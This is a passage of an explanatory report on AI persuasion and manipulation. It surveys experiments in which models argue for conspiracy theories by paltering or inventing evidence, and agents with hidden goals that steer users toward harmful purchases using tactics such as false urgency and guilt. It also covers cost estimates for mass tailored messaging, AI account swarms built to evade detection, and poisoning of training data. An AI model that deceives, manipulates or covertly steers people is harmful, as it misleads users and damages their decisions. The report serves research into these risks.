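All of these conversations were in writing, where AI has its greatest advantage in speed. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Ethan Busby and colleagues tested spoken persuasion. About 4,300 American adults talked by phone with an AI caller about government spending on either national defence or aid to the poor. The caller had the same instructions in every call, but its voice was randomly chosen to be male or female.

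The voice made no meaningful difference. According to the research group's summary, *The sound of persuasion*, the experiment was meant to separate the effect of a speaker's voice from that of their arguments, which is nearly impossible with human callers. People changed their views more on defence than on aid, and women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men. The experiment included no human callers, so it leaves open whether AI would keep its lead on the phone. The tie with the coached debaters suggests that much of the lead would disappear, because people would soon hang up on a caller who recited 300 words in reply to every remark.

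### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If the number of claims matters more than their truth, AI should be able to persuade people of things that are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

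Three of the experiments used GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model was not told to be accurate, it misled people about as well as it corrected them, and the standard safeguards made almost no difference. Participants also rated its arguments more highly when it argued for the theory than against it, perhaps because they already half believed the theory.

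The instruction cut the model's power to mislead by about two-thirds but barely affected its power to correct. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it once it had started listing accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it had about 64% of its usual effect. By a rough calculation from these figures, weaker arguments account for about three-fifths of the drop and the model's failure to comply accounts for the rest.

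This seems to conflict with the finding that false claims are a by-product. The likely explanation is that most policy questions have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a model can drop its false claims and still have enough to say. A false conspiracy theory has fewer true facts in its favour, but the model used those it had to mislead, by leaving out context or placing true statements side by side to imply a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering". Fact-checkers have trouble with it because each sentence may be true on its own.

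The fourth experiment told newer models to argue for a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 41% of Claude's claims for the theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, so the models with the highest share of false claims weren't the most persuasive. GPT-5.2's result shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three companies had not done so.

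The damage was reversible, at least in the short term. After the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. People were also more careful in public than in private. When participants wrote mock social media posts, conversations arguing against a theory strongly affected what they said they would share, while conversations arguing for it had little effect.

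### Why people argue back less

AI may also persuade better because people know they are talking to AI, regardless of what it writes. Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher, describes a study in *From People to Prompts* (2026) in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite view. An AI model wrote all the partner's replies, but some participants believed that they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

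People argued less with AI because they didn't expect to persuade it. In pilot studies, they described AI as having a fixed position or no real opinion. Tomaino argues that people defend their views partly to win the other person over, and that without this motive they are more open to what they hear.

Participants in the 2026 experiments may also have argued back more when they thought their partner was human. They weren't told whether it was, but a 300-word reply in under a second is a strong hint that it's an AI, and they rated the slowed-down AI as more human. Some of the effect of slowing the AI down could therefore come from people arguing back more.

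Warning people that they are dealing with AI is unlikely to protect them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that such labels did not make written messages less persuasive. But people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026). A label identifying who is paying for the argument might work better than one disclosing only that AI wrote it.

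### Whether a flood of claims is manipulation

Unlike companion apps that pressure users emotionally to stay, the persuaders in these experiments mostly cited evidence, which is what people are supposed to respond to. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that this is a good thing. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* attributes the models' persuasiveness more to an accumulation of claims than to psychological manipulation. But accumulating claims can also be manipulative, depending on what the claims are and why the system chose them.

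Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, true and relevant claims are rational persuasion, however many there are and even if they present only one side, as a barrister's closing speech does. False claims are manipulation if they are likely to degrade the listener's decision, even if true claims might have persuaded the listener just as well. A conversation with 15 true claims and seven false ones contains both, and calling it evidence-based would overstate its accuracy.

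Quantity also makes false claims harder to catch. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, a listener has time to check any one claim but not all of them, and the experiments show that people cannot spot the false ones by instinct. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, adds that democratic persuasion needs reliable information about many positions, whereas each of these models argued for one.

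On Klenk's view, true claims can also be manipulative. The reward model in the 2025 project chose whichever reply it predicted would move the listener furthest, regardless of whether the reply revealed a good reason, and on this view that indifference makes it manipulation. Many of the debaters, who were paid a cash bonus for every point they moved someone, would count as manipulative too, so the view gives no reason to think that AI is worse than they were.

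Researchers could test how much the false claims matter. After a conversation about policy, they could give participants a list of the false claims, with no further argument, and ask for a third rating. If most of the shift remained, the true claims would have been enough to produce it. Costello and colleagues' corrections come close to this test, but a persuasive AI delivered them in another conversation, so some of the drop in belief may have come from new persuasion.

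## Whether personal tailoring and emotional pressure add to AI's influence

AI models seem to persuade mainly by making many claims in a conversation, but many people worry more that a model will use what it knows about them or play on their emotions. In most experiments so far, arguments tailored with personal data have been little more persuasive than good general ones. Models told to use manipulative tactics have often changed no more minds than models given only a goal.

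### Three uses of personal data

The word "microtargeting" can cover three practices. A bank selling loans can use its records to choose which customers to write to, which is targeting. It can explain the loan to each customer using that person's income and bills, which is tailoring. Or it can wait until a customer is panicking about an overdue bill and press them to sign that night, which exploits a known weakness. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, targeting and tailoring can be honest, but exploiting the panic is manipulation.

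Targeting can win more votes even if every recipient gets the same message. Suppose a message persuades 4 in every 100 undecided voters and nobody else, and a quarter of voters are undecided. Sending it to 10,000 random voters wins 100 votes, while sending it to 10,000 undecided voters wins 400. The campaign needs a good list of undecided voters to do this, but it doesn't need generative AI.

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages:

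gain from tailoring = average effect of each person's best message − average effect of the best single message

Tailoring adds to persuasion only when different people respond best to different arguments and the system can match them well enough. Suppose one argument moves younger people by 8 points and older people by 4, another does the reverse, and the two groups are equally large. Using either argument for everyone moves people by 6 points on average. Giving each group the argument that works better on it raises the average to 8, but the gain disappears if the system chooses wrongly half the time. If the first argument worked better on both groups, tailoring would add nothing. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research suggesting that this is common in politics, where a persuasive message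 tends to move people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways.

### A debate experiment that favoured tailoring

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate political and social questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

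When GPT-4 had personal data about participants, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side were 81.2% higher (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%) than in debates between two people without such data. This figure is easy to mistake for the gain from tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, presents it as the effect of personal data without mentioning that the comparison was with human debaters.

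Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so adding the data raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49%. That comparison uses 150 debates of each kind and is only just statistically significant (P = 0.04). Human debaters gained nothing measurable from the same data. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data over humans was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

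### Why other experiments found less

Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write short political messages on four issues. Some were tailored to the reader's characteristics, some were tailored to the wrong characteristics, and the rest made the best general case the model could. Averaged across the issues, the tailored messages moved readers by 4.83 points, the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12 and the general ones by 6.20. The differences between the tailored messages and the other two kinds could be due to chance. Messages that used nine characteristics did no better than those that used one.

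One explanation they offer is that GPT-4 relied on a stereotype of what each group believes. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that their result concerns demographic tailoring and that they expect other designs to find gains.

Two later studies also found small gains or none. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, on immigration and schools. Neither tailored messages nor conversations clearly beat a single general message, though the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a 2025 project large enough to detect much smaller differences, and found that personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. They tried three methods: putting the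 data in the model's instructions, training the model on personalised conversations, and giving the data to the reward model that chose its replies. None added more than a point.

Differences in the task may explain part of the conflict. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it couldn't make many claims. Choosing the right argument probably matters more when there is room for only one. In the 2025 project, the model could make many claims and use the objections in people's replies, so even its "untailored" conversations were partly tailored. Researchers could test this explanation by separately varying the length of the model's replies and its access to personal data.

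The measured effect of tailoring also depends on what it is compared with. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes election experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. In three of them, every chatbot tailored its answers, and an analysis of the conversations identified tailoring as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot did not tailor, and found no significant difference. Comparing tailored messages only with mismatched ones can also mislead. In the two studies of donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), mismatched messages did worst both times, but well-tailored messages beat general ones in only one study.

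Whether tailoring works may depend most on the kind of data it uses. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that there is no reason to expect it to work when it uses traits that people don't weigh in their decisions, and that personality or moral values should work better. There is some evidence for this from political advertising. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reported that advertisements were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that this advantage persisted when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. But advertisements are short, like GPT-4's turns in the debates, so these results don't show that personality data would add much to a long conversation full of evidence.

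Clumsy tailoring can even make an assistant less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues had 407 people judge a budget for flood barriers in a fictional city, then talk to an assistant that argued against the experts' recommendation. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but with some people it announced that it would explain them in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies, and with some it added praise and emojis. Each change on its own made the assistant less persuasive, though the two together did about as well as the plain version. An analogy from someone's hobby gives them no new reason to change their mind, and announcing it may make them wary.

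### Agents with a hidden goal

The tailoring experiments mostly tested open arguments about policy. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could steer people into choices that would harm them. Their 233 participants considered hypothetical purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchase scenarios, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that went over budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription.

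Participants rated the options, talked with one of three versions of GPT-4o and rated the options again:

- The neutral agent had instructions to help the user.
- The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering the user towards one harmful option. Its instructions awarded it points for success and told it to consider the weaknesses that go with the user's personality.
- The strategy-equipped agent had the same instructions and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

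| Share of cases | Neutral | Manipulative | Strategy-equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row, but the gap is large either way.)

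The hidden goal alone caused most of the harm. Adding the list of tactics did not increase the share of harmful moves, although it seemed to shift people's ratings somewhat further in the purchase scenarios. The tactics may also have made the agent easier to detect. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked to the strategy-equipped agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the manipulative agent and nobody for the neutral one. With about 39 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate added effect from the tactics.

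The experiment also can't show whether tailoring helped, because all three agents had the participant's personality scores. People with lower self-esteem moved more towards harmful purchases, which hints that targeting might work.

The choices were hypothetical, so these percentages are limited evidence about real decisions. The participants spent no money and had no real friendship at stake, and the products had no brand names to look up. Someone spending their own savings might check reviews or ask a relative. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, and some of those people may be easier to manipulate. The harm in real life could therefore be smaller or larger.

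### How often models try tactics, and how often they work

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* put small amounts of money at stake and measured the use of manipulative tactics separately from their success. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards they could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same goal but was told not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

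The two measures were:

propensity = replies with at least one manipulative tactic / all replies

efficacy = odds of a change in belief or an action after talking to AI / the same odds after reading the cards

The researchers counted eight kinds of tactic: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging other people or groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. In the policy conversations, the only ones in which they counted tactics, 30.3% of replies contained at least one when the instructions asked for tactics, compared with 8.8% when the model had only a goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective on policy, and both were more effective than the cards.

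On investments, the version with tactics strengthened people's existing views more often than the version with only a goal, but it didn't change more minds or lead more people to stake their bonus. On supplements, it did change more minds. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on almost every measure, so a company can't assume that a model that seems safe in one setting is safe in another.

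People were less likely to shift in the direction the model was pushing in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged others or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations. A model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. Researchers would have to assign individual tactics at random to measure their effects.

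Further evidence suggests that emotional pressure is an unreliable way to influence people. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which emotional language in conversations about charity changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they gave. Curiosity kept people talking to companion apps, but guilt did not. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people sought everyday advice from a chatbot that had a hidden incentive in some conditions. The manipulative strategies that automated detectors found did not predict how much people's beliefs changed.

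A developer therefore can't use a count of tactics to estimate how many people a model will sway. A change in beliefs doesn't show that the model manipulated anyone either, because the efficacy measure includes people persuaded by a good argument. The eight categories could also miss a calm reply that misleads with a false statistic.

When models have no hidden goal, they seem to persuade mostly with information. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) found some form of persuasion in virtually all the simulated everyday conversations studied, usually appeals to logic or numbers. The models used emotional strategies more often when the subject was mental health. People answering similar questions on Reddit used more negative emotion and personal testimony than the models did.

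### What years of chat history could add

The models in these experiments had about as much information on each person as a short questionnaire can collect. A chatbot that stores memories of its user may have information about their debts, illnesses and quarrels, and which arguments they accepted last time. Research on tailoring provides little evidence about the effect of such detailed information. When Hölbling and colleagues reviewed the experiments on AI persuasion in 2025, they found only one that explicitly tailored messages to the person.

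Existing results give some reason to expect only a modest gain in political persuasion from personal tailoring. The 2025 project gave models more than demographics, including people's own written reasons for their views, and still gained less than a point. Learning what works on one person is also hard because their reactions vary so much between conversations. If one approach works better on someone by 2 points, but their reactions vary from one conversation to the next with an SD of 20 points, the standard error of the measured difference after n conversations with each approach is 20 × √(2/n). Getting this down to 1 point, half the true difference, would take 800 conversations with each approach. A company could need fewer by pooling data from similar users, but then it would be learning about groups, which seem to differ little in how they respond.

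Detailed personal data looks more useful in tests with simulated people. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), an AI judge scored persuasive dialogues, and models did significantly better when they had the simulated client's full profile. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system that records which strategies worked on a persona in earlier sessions, and why, and uses this record in conversations spread over several years. Neither result shows how far a real person's views would move, especially since a simulated person may follow their profile more closely than a real one does.

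Chat history is more likely to matter for exploiting weaknesses. Someone who has just lost their job may mention it, so a company doesn't need 800 conversations to find out. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to use small cues to identify which simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. These results suggest that ordinary training could teach a model to find such weaknesses. Long records could also help a company learn which products look better than they are. In the economic model of *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, users lose from this when the misleading attraction lasts, but benefit from AI when the attraction fades quickly.

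To measure the effect of personal tailoring, researchers could ask volunteers to share their real chat histories and then have the same model advise each of them on a purchase. The model would be randomly given a volunteer's full history, a one-page profile or nothing. None of the experiments above did this. Google DeepMind's researchers left highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work, along with manipulation in companionship and romance, where users may tell a chatbot the most about themselves.

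## How AI makes persuasive content cheap and plentiful

In the largest experiment on tailoring messages, using personal data increased a message's effect by about 5%. No campaign would pay a writer to compose a separate message for every voter for so small a gain, but a language model can do it for about a hundredth of a cent per message, which makes even tiny gains worthwhile. Much of the disagreement about AI and manipulation is over how much this cheap writing matters when readers' attention is still scarce.

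### The price of a million messages

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the jobs that a language model can take over in a misleading campaign: writing a false story, translating it and adapting it to local conditions, rewording it for different audiences, playing invented people and writing comments.

Suppose a campaign wants a million short messages, each fitted to its recipient. For each one, the model reads 500 tokens (instructions and some facts about the person) and writes 150, or about 110 words. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives a price of $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, so the bill is:

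500 × $0.10 + 150 × $0.50 = $125

For comparison, if a human writer earns $15 an hour and needs five minutes per message, a million messages would cost $1.25 million and take about 42 people a year to write.

Conversations cost more, because the model processes the whole conversation again before each reply. The table assumes ten 400-token replies from the model, 50-token answers from the other person, and a human persuader who spends 14 minutes on each conversation, the median in the 2026 experiments.

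| Who writes | A million messages | A million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $125 | $4,600 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $280 | $10,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $5,000 | $183,000 |
| People at $15 an hour | $1.25 million | $3.5 million |

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists the price of Gemini 4 Carbon, a larger model, which took effect on 1 December 2026. Google also charges for the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and 500 tokens of reasoning per message would triple the $5,000 cost. Prices can fall quickly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026, about a month after announcing the model (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Before the cut, the million messages would have cost $1,400.

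A campaign saves less than the gap between $125 and $1.25 million, because it would never have spent the larger sum. Without AI, it would have paid someone to write one good message and sent that to everybody, losing only the small gain from tailoring. AI saves much more on work that must be done separately for each person, such as answering their objections.

Writing is also a small part of the total cost. Campaigns in the 2024 US presidential election spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements, according to *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025). If showing one person a message costs one cent, reaching a million people costs $10,000, which is 80 times as much as having Haiku write a message to each of them.

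### Why automatic testing still needs readers

A model can write a thousand versions of a message, and software can keep whichever performs best, as Meta's advertising system already does on live traffic. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect that networks of AI-run accounts may run "millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning versions at machine speed.

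Each test uses up attention, however. By a common rule of thumb, the number of views that each version needs is:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average click rate and d is the smallest difference the test should reliably detect. Meta's AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%. To detect that difference between two texts, a company would have to show each one about 124,000 times. At a cent per view, that would cost $1,240 per text, ten times the cost of having Haiku write a million messages. A million such tests would take about 250 billion views.

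Larger differences between messages take fewer views to detect, and a difference ten times as large needs only a hundredth of the views. A company can also pool results from many texts, as Meta did to train its reward model, or test messages on simulated readers. El and Zou's simulated shoppers chose the trained model's sales pitches almost exactly as often as real people did, and simulating them cost little more than writing the pitches. If testing does become as fast as Schroeder and colleagues expect, most of it will probably use simulated audiences and be subject to their errors.

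### Who makes synthetic filler, and how it earns money

People call unwanted or low-quality AI-generated content "slop". Established companies make some of it. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025), in *Slopaganda*, cite a *Guardian* report that News Corp Australia was producing 3,000 "local" AI stories a week. They expect slop to be especially alarming, because content about threats and conspiracy theories holds people's attention and AI can produce it endlessly. The earlier studies of social media found that outrage also gets content shared.

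But filler can make money without provoking emotion or even having a listener. Streaming services pay for music by the play, so a fraudster can upload tracks and have software play them. An unknown song with a million plays would attract notice, so the fraudster uses AI to generate enough tracks to spread the fake plays thinly.

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the French streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days. Yet these tracks drew only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, real listening to AI music makes up 0.3% of all streams. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on the fake streams it detects.

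Deezer received 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day in April, up from 10,000 just over a year earlier, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). These tracks made up 1–3% of streams in both April and October, a range too wide to show whether listening grew along with uploads.

The 1–3% share of streams is a poor measure of what listeners want, because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and playlists, so people mostly hear them only if they look for them. Comparing that share with AI's share of uploads is also unfair, because AI tracks make up half of the new music but compete for streams with every song in the catalogue. Most new songs by people presumably get few streams too. A fairer comparison would take AI and human tracks by unknown artists, uploaded in the same week, and recommend both equally often.

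People who join Deezer from other services give some idea of what happens without its filter. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 who joined in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two figures describe different groups, and one track in a library of hundreds is not much, but many people had evidently saved AI music without knowing it.

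Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, argue that an earlier paper, *Why Slop Matters*, neglects the social and technical context of slop. Deezer's figures show why that context matters. Most of the tracks exist because streaming services pay for plays, and their quality has little to do with it.

### Slopaganda

Klincewicz and colleagues coined "slopaganda" for unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They argue that it can target individuals, whereas a newspaper looks the same to every reader, and that it exceeds older propaganda by orders of magnitude in scale, speed and scope (the variety of audiences and contexts its messages can fit). They also expect it to be more persuasive, because people tend to find a statement more believable after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

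The prices above suggest that the claims about scale and speed are the most secure. Targeting has added little in experiments so far. On repetition, Simon and Altay cite studies in which the illusory truth effect disappeared when people didn't trust the source. In another study they cite, repeating false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. Repetition may therefore help a flood of posts from unknown accounts less than it would help the same posts from a trusted politician. Klincewicz and colleagues themselves call for more research on how repetition combines with other influences.

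The word "unwanted" is also a problem in the definition of slopaganda. A partisan may welcome an AI-generated picture that humiliates the other side. The picture would then not count as slopaganda for that viewer, although it may do more harm than one that everybody scrolls past.

Klincewicz and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Adam Morton, also distinguish the leaders of a movement from the officials who authorise its actions and the followers who carry them out. An official can use a plausible story to justify a decision without believing it. An experiment that measures changes in belief would miss this use.

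### Invented crowds

Schroeder and colleagues are concerned about malicious AI swarms, which they define as sets of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. An ordinary bot network posts the same message many times, but a swarm would look more like strangers who happen to agree. Platforms have usually found fake accounts by looking for groups that behave suspiciously alike, which is harder when each account behaves differently.

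Agreement among strangers is good evidence only if they made up their minds separately. Suppose a resident has no idea whether a bridge is safe, and each neighbour's opinion is right 60% of the time. If five neighbours independently post that it is unsafe, the odds that they are right are (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If one person is running all five accounts, the resident has heard only one opinion, and the probability that it is right is at most 60%, assuming it is sincere.

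Fake accounts can also mislead people about what their neighbours think, even if they change nobody's mind about the bridge. Most members of an online group never post, so the visible comments are a small sample. If 8 people comment in favour of closing the bridge and 12 against, ten fake accounts in favour can turn a 40% minority into a 60% majority. Someone who opposes the closure may then keep quiet, or a councillor may give way.

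Schroeder and colleagues argue that people base their opinions more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. This seems at odds with the experiments in which models that supplied facts were the most persuasive, but their participants talked to one partner and never saw a crowd. Simon and Altay cite research suggesting that people consistently trust their own intuitions over what others tell them. If so, the resident's opinion would change less than the arithmetic implies, whether or not the neighbours were real.

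Some parts of this already exist. Schroeder and colleagues cite deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory studies in which AI changed firmly held beliefs. They also describe private sellers who offer everything from inflated follower counts to coordinated campaigns at very low prices. They do not document a swarm with all five features, and they present its effects on democracy as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the argument to Africa, describes swarms entering political communities there as "a plausible scenario".

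A successful swarm would be hard to recognise, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none exists. The companies best placed to detect one have mixed motives. Fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, but too many of them may drive real users away. Schroeder and colleagues expect companies to settle for keeping the problem tolerable.

### Websites written for chatbots

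A publisher can reach people without competing for their attention by getting a chatbot to pass on its content. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and cite the pages they use, so content from a page with hardly any visitors can reach a chatbot's many users.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, one man used AI to build and then ran a website called the Ballot Brief, which chatbots cited in their answers to election questions. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes *Washington Post* tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on voter guides from non-profit organisations, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. The site's owner, Ben Torres Ezrick, had previously been chief marketing officer of Rumble,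 a video service popular with the American right.

The *Post* found many mistakes on the site. It had merged two candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile, and it credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the error about Husted. These mistakes look like the results of automated writing that nobody checked. The passages Werdmuller quotes from the *Post* describe errors, not the slant to the right that he worries about.

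Other studies of election answers are more reassuring. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) found that chatbots relied mostly on government websites and news media, and that no model endorsed misleading claims more than 4% of the time. These results are compatible with the *Post*'s, because the *Post* measured the share of answers that cited a site, not the site's share of all citations. If each answer cites ten pages, a site that appears once in 22% of answers accounts for only 2.2% of citations.

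The Ballot Brief may have done well because voters had questions that few other sites answered. States United, an American pro-democracy organisation, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections in six states from late 2025 and early 2026. Answers about candidates were often incomplete, and their main source was Wikipedia. By October, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT had a direct supply of information on registration, deadlines and polling places, compiled with election officials. This information did not cover what a little-known candidate for Congress had done.

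AI-written sources are common beyond elections. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the pages the chatbots cited through an AI-text detector. It classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest share on political questions. The figure measures how often chatbots cite such pages, not how often they mislead people, since an AI-written page can be accurate.

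Publishers can also target the data that companies use to train AI models. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of web domains that are awkward to use and get few human visitors. They infer that the network is mainly meant for the software that collects text for AI models. If a developer trains a model on those pages, it can repeat their claims in its answers without citing them. The network's design is good evidence of what its operators want, but not of whether they have succeeded.

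### Whether demand sets the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that this extra supply should matter little. False stories were already free and abundant before generative AI, and most of them went unnoticed. The average internet user consumes very little misinformation. A small, active group consumes most of it, and its members stand out for strong partisanship or distrust of institutions, not for better access. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries. More supply would have an effect only if people wanted misinformation they couldn't find, and Simon, Altay and Mercier see no sign of that.

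They give a similar answer to the worry that AI will make false stories more appealing. Journalists can use AI too, and people read far more reliable news than false news. If someone reads 50 reliable articles for every false one, a 10% increase in both adds five reliable articles and a tenth of a false one. They estimate that AI would have to improve the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before people's extra reading contained more misinformation than reliable content. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from rich democracies with competitive media.

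Simon and Altay concluded after the 2024 elections that the predicted flood of effective AI misinformation had not come. In a related dispute, Altay and Mercier (2026) argue in *Misinformation is a symptom* that people's willingness to believe false stories reflects deeper problems such as polarisation and mistrust. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) reply in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that misinformation can also feed the problems that make people receptive to it. If they are right, the supply of misinformation affects later demand for it, so the two are harder to separate than the objection assumes.

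The best reply is that, although few people look for falsehoods, cheap AI content reaches them by resembling what they do look for. A voter who asks Copilot about a candidate wants a correct answer, and the Ballot Brief met that demand with a page that was sometimes wrong. The listeners with AI tracks in their playlists wanted music. People in a local group want to know what their neighbours think, and invented neighbours would mislead them. Simon, Altay and Mercier allow that supply matters where people can't find what they want, and reliable information about minor candidates is often scarce.

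AI may also reduce the supply of reliable information. In an economic model by Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet, AI makes information easier to gather and transmit but harms the production of information. Li (2025), in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”*, explains that this can shift the mix of truth and lies. The shift could happen even if demand for lies does not increase.

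The objection remains strong for a flood of fake articles and posts competing for space in a crowded feed, which is what most people picture when they worry about AI propaganda, but it is weaker for conversation. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation as "entirely speculative". Companion apps have since shown that many people will talk to a machine at length. A ten-reply conversation now costs about half a cent, though the operator still has to find someone willing to talk.

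## Whether AI persuasion works outside experiments

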